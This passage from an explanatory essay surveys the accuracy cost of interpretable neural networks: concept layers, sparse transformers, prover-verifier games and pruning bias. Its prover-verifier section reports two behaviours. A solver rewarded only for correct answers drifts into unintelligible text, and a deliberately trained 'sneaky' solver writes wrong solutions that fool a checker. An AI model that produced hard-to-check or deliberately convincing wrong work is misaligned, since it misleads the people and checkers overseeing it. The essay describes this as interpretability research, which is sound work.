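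Saralajew and colleagues then restricted each concept score to evidence from one small patch of the image, 33 by 33 pixels. The accuracy of species predictions based on these scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Even then, the network often used the bird's head to score concepts about its wings or tail. Training on each photograph's own labels reduced this problem but lowered species accuracy to 25 percent.

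They also blurred the body part a concept refers to. In one popular type of concept network, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases. A birdwatcher who corrected "red wing" after looking at the wing would be changing a number that barely depended on the wing. Prototype networks may have a similar problem, because a network's internal features need not correspond to the part of the photograph where they appear.

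The drop from 72 to 43 percent is a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by making the concepts depend on local evidence. It probably overstates the loss from legibility in general, because a single paid worker annotated each photograph, a richer list of concepts might separate the species better, and a patch can be too small to show a bird's shape.

A much smaller loss is possible if the concepts come from the network itself. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained network and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal signals into thousands of separate patterns. It then picks the patterns that best reproduce a black-box classifier's output, and the final model adds up only those. On six image datasets, the final model used 145 patterns on average and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the black box. On a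 dataset of sentences from medical abstracts, it used 100 patterns and lost only 0.02 points. On skin lesions, which were harder, it needed 135 patterns to reach 90 percent of its own final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98 percent.

These figures measure what is lost by making only the last step legible. The black box and its replacement both relied on the same large network, which nobody can read. The patterns also have no names until a person or another program supplies them. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that their model will copy any shortcut the black box uses, though a person can review 145 patterns for shortcuts more easily than several thousand.

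### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters and a built-in concept layer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company made it. They first built a program that labelled more than a trillion tokens, or pieces of words, with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses its next token, the layer splits the model's internal state into

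named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

and the score of each possible token is the sum of what the three parts contribute. The last step is therefore additive, like an EBM, but a very large network computes the inputs.

Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because less training would also have made the model weaker. Madsen and colleagues ran a cleaner test, comparing small models with and without the layer. Ten times more computing power reduced the best achievable loss, a measure of error in predicting text, by about 13 percent without the layer and about 15 percent with it.

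The faster improvement is partly an artefact of the layer's relative size. The layer made up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models, which held them back, but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer reduces performance only slightly and that this effect does not grow with scale. Their results support this up to 8 billion parameters, although Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 they had predicted from the small models.

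It is less clear how much of the model people can read. The company measures how much predictions depend on the concept layer, but it counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. A model could therefore score highly even if its predictions relied mostly on unnamed concepts. Adding unnamed signals to a network for identifying birds creates the same weakness.

### Networks with most connections removed

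In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole computation readable. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero. A weight is the strength of one connection, so setting it to zero removes the connection. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

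To measure legibility, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted parts of the model until only the smallest group that could still do the task remained, which they call a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects the opening mark, another records which type it is, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text.

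The researchers also found a fault by reading a circuit. To close a list inside another list, the model has to track how deeply the lists are nested, which it does by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the signal, and when they tried one, the model closed the list with the wrong brackets. Dense models of similar ability, which nobody could read, made the same mistake.

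For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of surviving connections the same improves both. The main drawback is the computing power required. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones, and they found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of surviving connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still reports both problems.

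A model with small circuits can still have parts that don't make sense. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed surviving connections one at a time, had a language model describe the kind of text on which each removal mattered, and tested the description on new text. The descriptions held up for 15 percent of the surviving connections in OpenAI's model and about 10 percent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. By this test, sparse models are much easier to read, but most of their surviving connections still have no short description that works.

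A cheaper option may be to limit how many neurons are active at once, instead of how many connections exist. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models on children's stories. In their main model, only eight neurons per layer in the network's feed-forward part respond to any one token. Given a short description of a neuron, another language model could tell whether the neuron would respond to new text 87 percent of the time. For a dense model with the same loss it was right 61 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. The results of all 35 models roughly fit the formula

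loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the relative width of the layers and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. The price is higher when the comparison is with an ordinary dense model. The main sparse model had eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model that matched its loss.

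### Solutions a weaker checker can follow

Someone who uses a model's answer may only need to know that it is right, not how the network produced it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this with GPT-4-family models solving grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow. It solved each problem in several ways, and later in training it wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right answer. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging its work.

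The researchers then added a checker, a model trained with about a thousandth of the solver's computing power. They rewarded the solver in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They trained a new checker on both kinds of solution and repeated the process for several rounds. By the end, the solver had become more accurate, and contractors judged its helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. But the solver was still less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the solver's accuracy at 60 percent and the other model's at 80 percent.

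Much of the loss probably comes from the reward, which is the checker's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem. Suppose the helpful solver writes four correct solutions, with scores of 6, 2, 2 and 2. The average is 3, so the first solution earns a reward of 3 and the others get −1 each, despite being correct. The solver therefore learns to avoid correct methods that the checker scores low, even if those methods work best on harder problems. The helpful and sneaky roles also use the same network, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning to be sneaky makes the helpful solver less accurate.

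They suggested dividing the work between two models, and Kim and Lee later tried this. One model solves the problem as well as it can, and a second rewrites the solution for the checker without changing the answer. The solver was right on 57.0 percent of test problems, and the rewritten solutions were right on 56.9 percent. A single model trained in roughly the original way was right on 22.3 percent.

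This nearly eliminates the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could follow the rewritten solutions. Their solver had only 7 billion parameters. They note that the single model could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its low score.

A rewritten solution is a kind of post-hoc explanation, but that matters less in maths than in lending. A valid proof shows that the answer is right however the solver found it, whereas a plausible reason for refusing a loan may not be the real one. The reader still has to catch mistakes, because the second model is meant to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and the solver was wrong 43 percent of the time.

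### Who bears the cost of a smaller network

None of these results shows whose errors increase when a network becomes legible. The closest evidence comes from pruning, in which developers remove connections to save memory and computing power. This evidence is only an analogy, because pruning a network does not necessarily make it legible. If a developer removes 95 percent of 10 million connections, the remaining 500,000 are no easier to understand.

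In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned networks that judge whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Removing 95 percent of the connections lowered accuracy only from 94.7 percent to about 93 percent, but the extra errors were unevenly distributed.

| People in the photographs | Relative increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 25% |
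| Young men | 8% |
| Older men | 49% |
| Younger people | 21% |
| Older people | 36% |

Blond men are rare in these photographs, and blond older men are even rarer. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) found more generally that pruning reduces accuracy most for classes that have few examples or are complex.

A likely reason is that the method keeps the connections that help most often. Suppose a network must classify 9,900 common photographs and 100 rare ones, and has room for only one of two groups of connections. The first group adds 2 percentage points of accuracy on the common photographs, or 198 correct answers. The second adds 60 points on the rare ones, or 60 correct answers. Keeping the first gives higher overall accuracy. Losing the second lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points, but it lowers accuracy on the rare photographs by 60 points. Many pruning programs remove the smallest weights,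 which can have the same effect, because a weight that helps with few training examples has fewer chances to grow.

The damage depends on how many connections the developer removes. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) examined networks with 80 to 99.5 percent of their connections removed. It found a notable increase in bias when at least 95 percent were removed, and only for certain protected attributes.

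OpenAI's sparse models also keep only the largest weights, which in the sparsest models are 0.1 percent of the total, so they may lose rare cases in the same way. Gao and colleagues measure the models' ability by average loss, which wouldn't show whether this happens. A regulator who wanted such models in a high-stakes system would need error rates for each group.

### From small models to the largest ones

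The work on checkable solutions is the most relevant to today's largest models because it changes how a model is trained, not how it is designed. The tension that Kirchner and colleagues found between correct and readable solutions may well persist in larger models, but the 20-point loss probably won't be the same, since it comes from one set of easy maths problems and one training method. Their method also needs problems with known answers, and its results depend on the size gap between solver and checker. When the checker was 10,000 times smaller than the solver, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. When the checker was as large as the solver, the solutions were accurate but still hard to read.

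Evidence for concept layers in language models comes from models with up to 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the layer would make up less than 1 percent of the largest models, but this calculation doesn't predict how the layer would affect performance or how much people could read. The bird results come from much smaller image networks, but they are still a warning for larger models because a network of any size can learn to predict a concept's label from the wrong evidence.

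The findings on sparse models come only from small ones, and building the largest models this way would take an impractical amount of computing power. Gao and colleagues are instead trying to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with links that translate between their internal signals. In early tests, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, passed the change through a link, and made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. If this worked on a large model, developers could keep the dense model and study selected behaviours, such as deception, through the sparse one. As with any post-hoc explanation, they would have to show that the sparse model matched the dense one on those behaviours.
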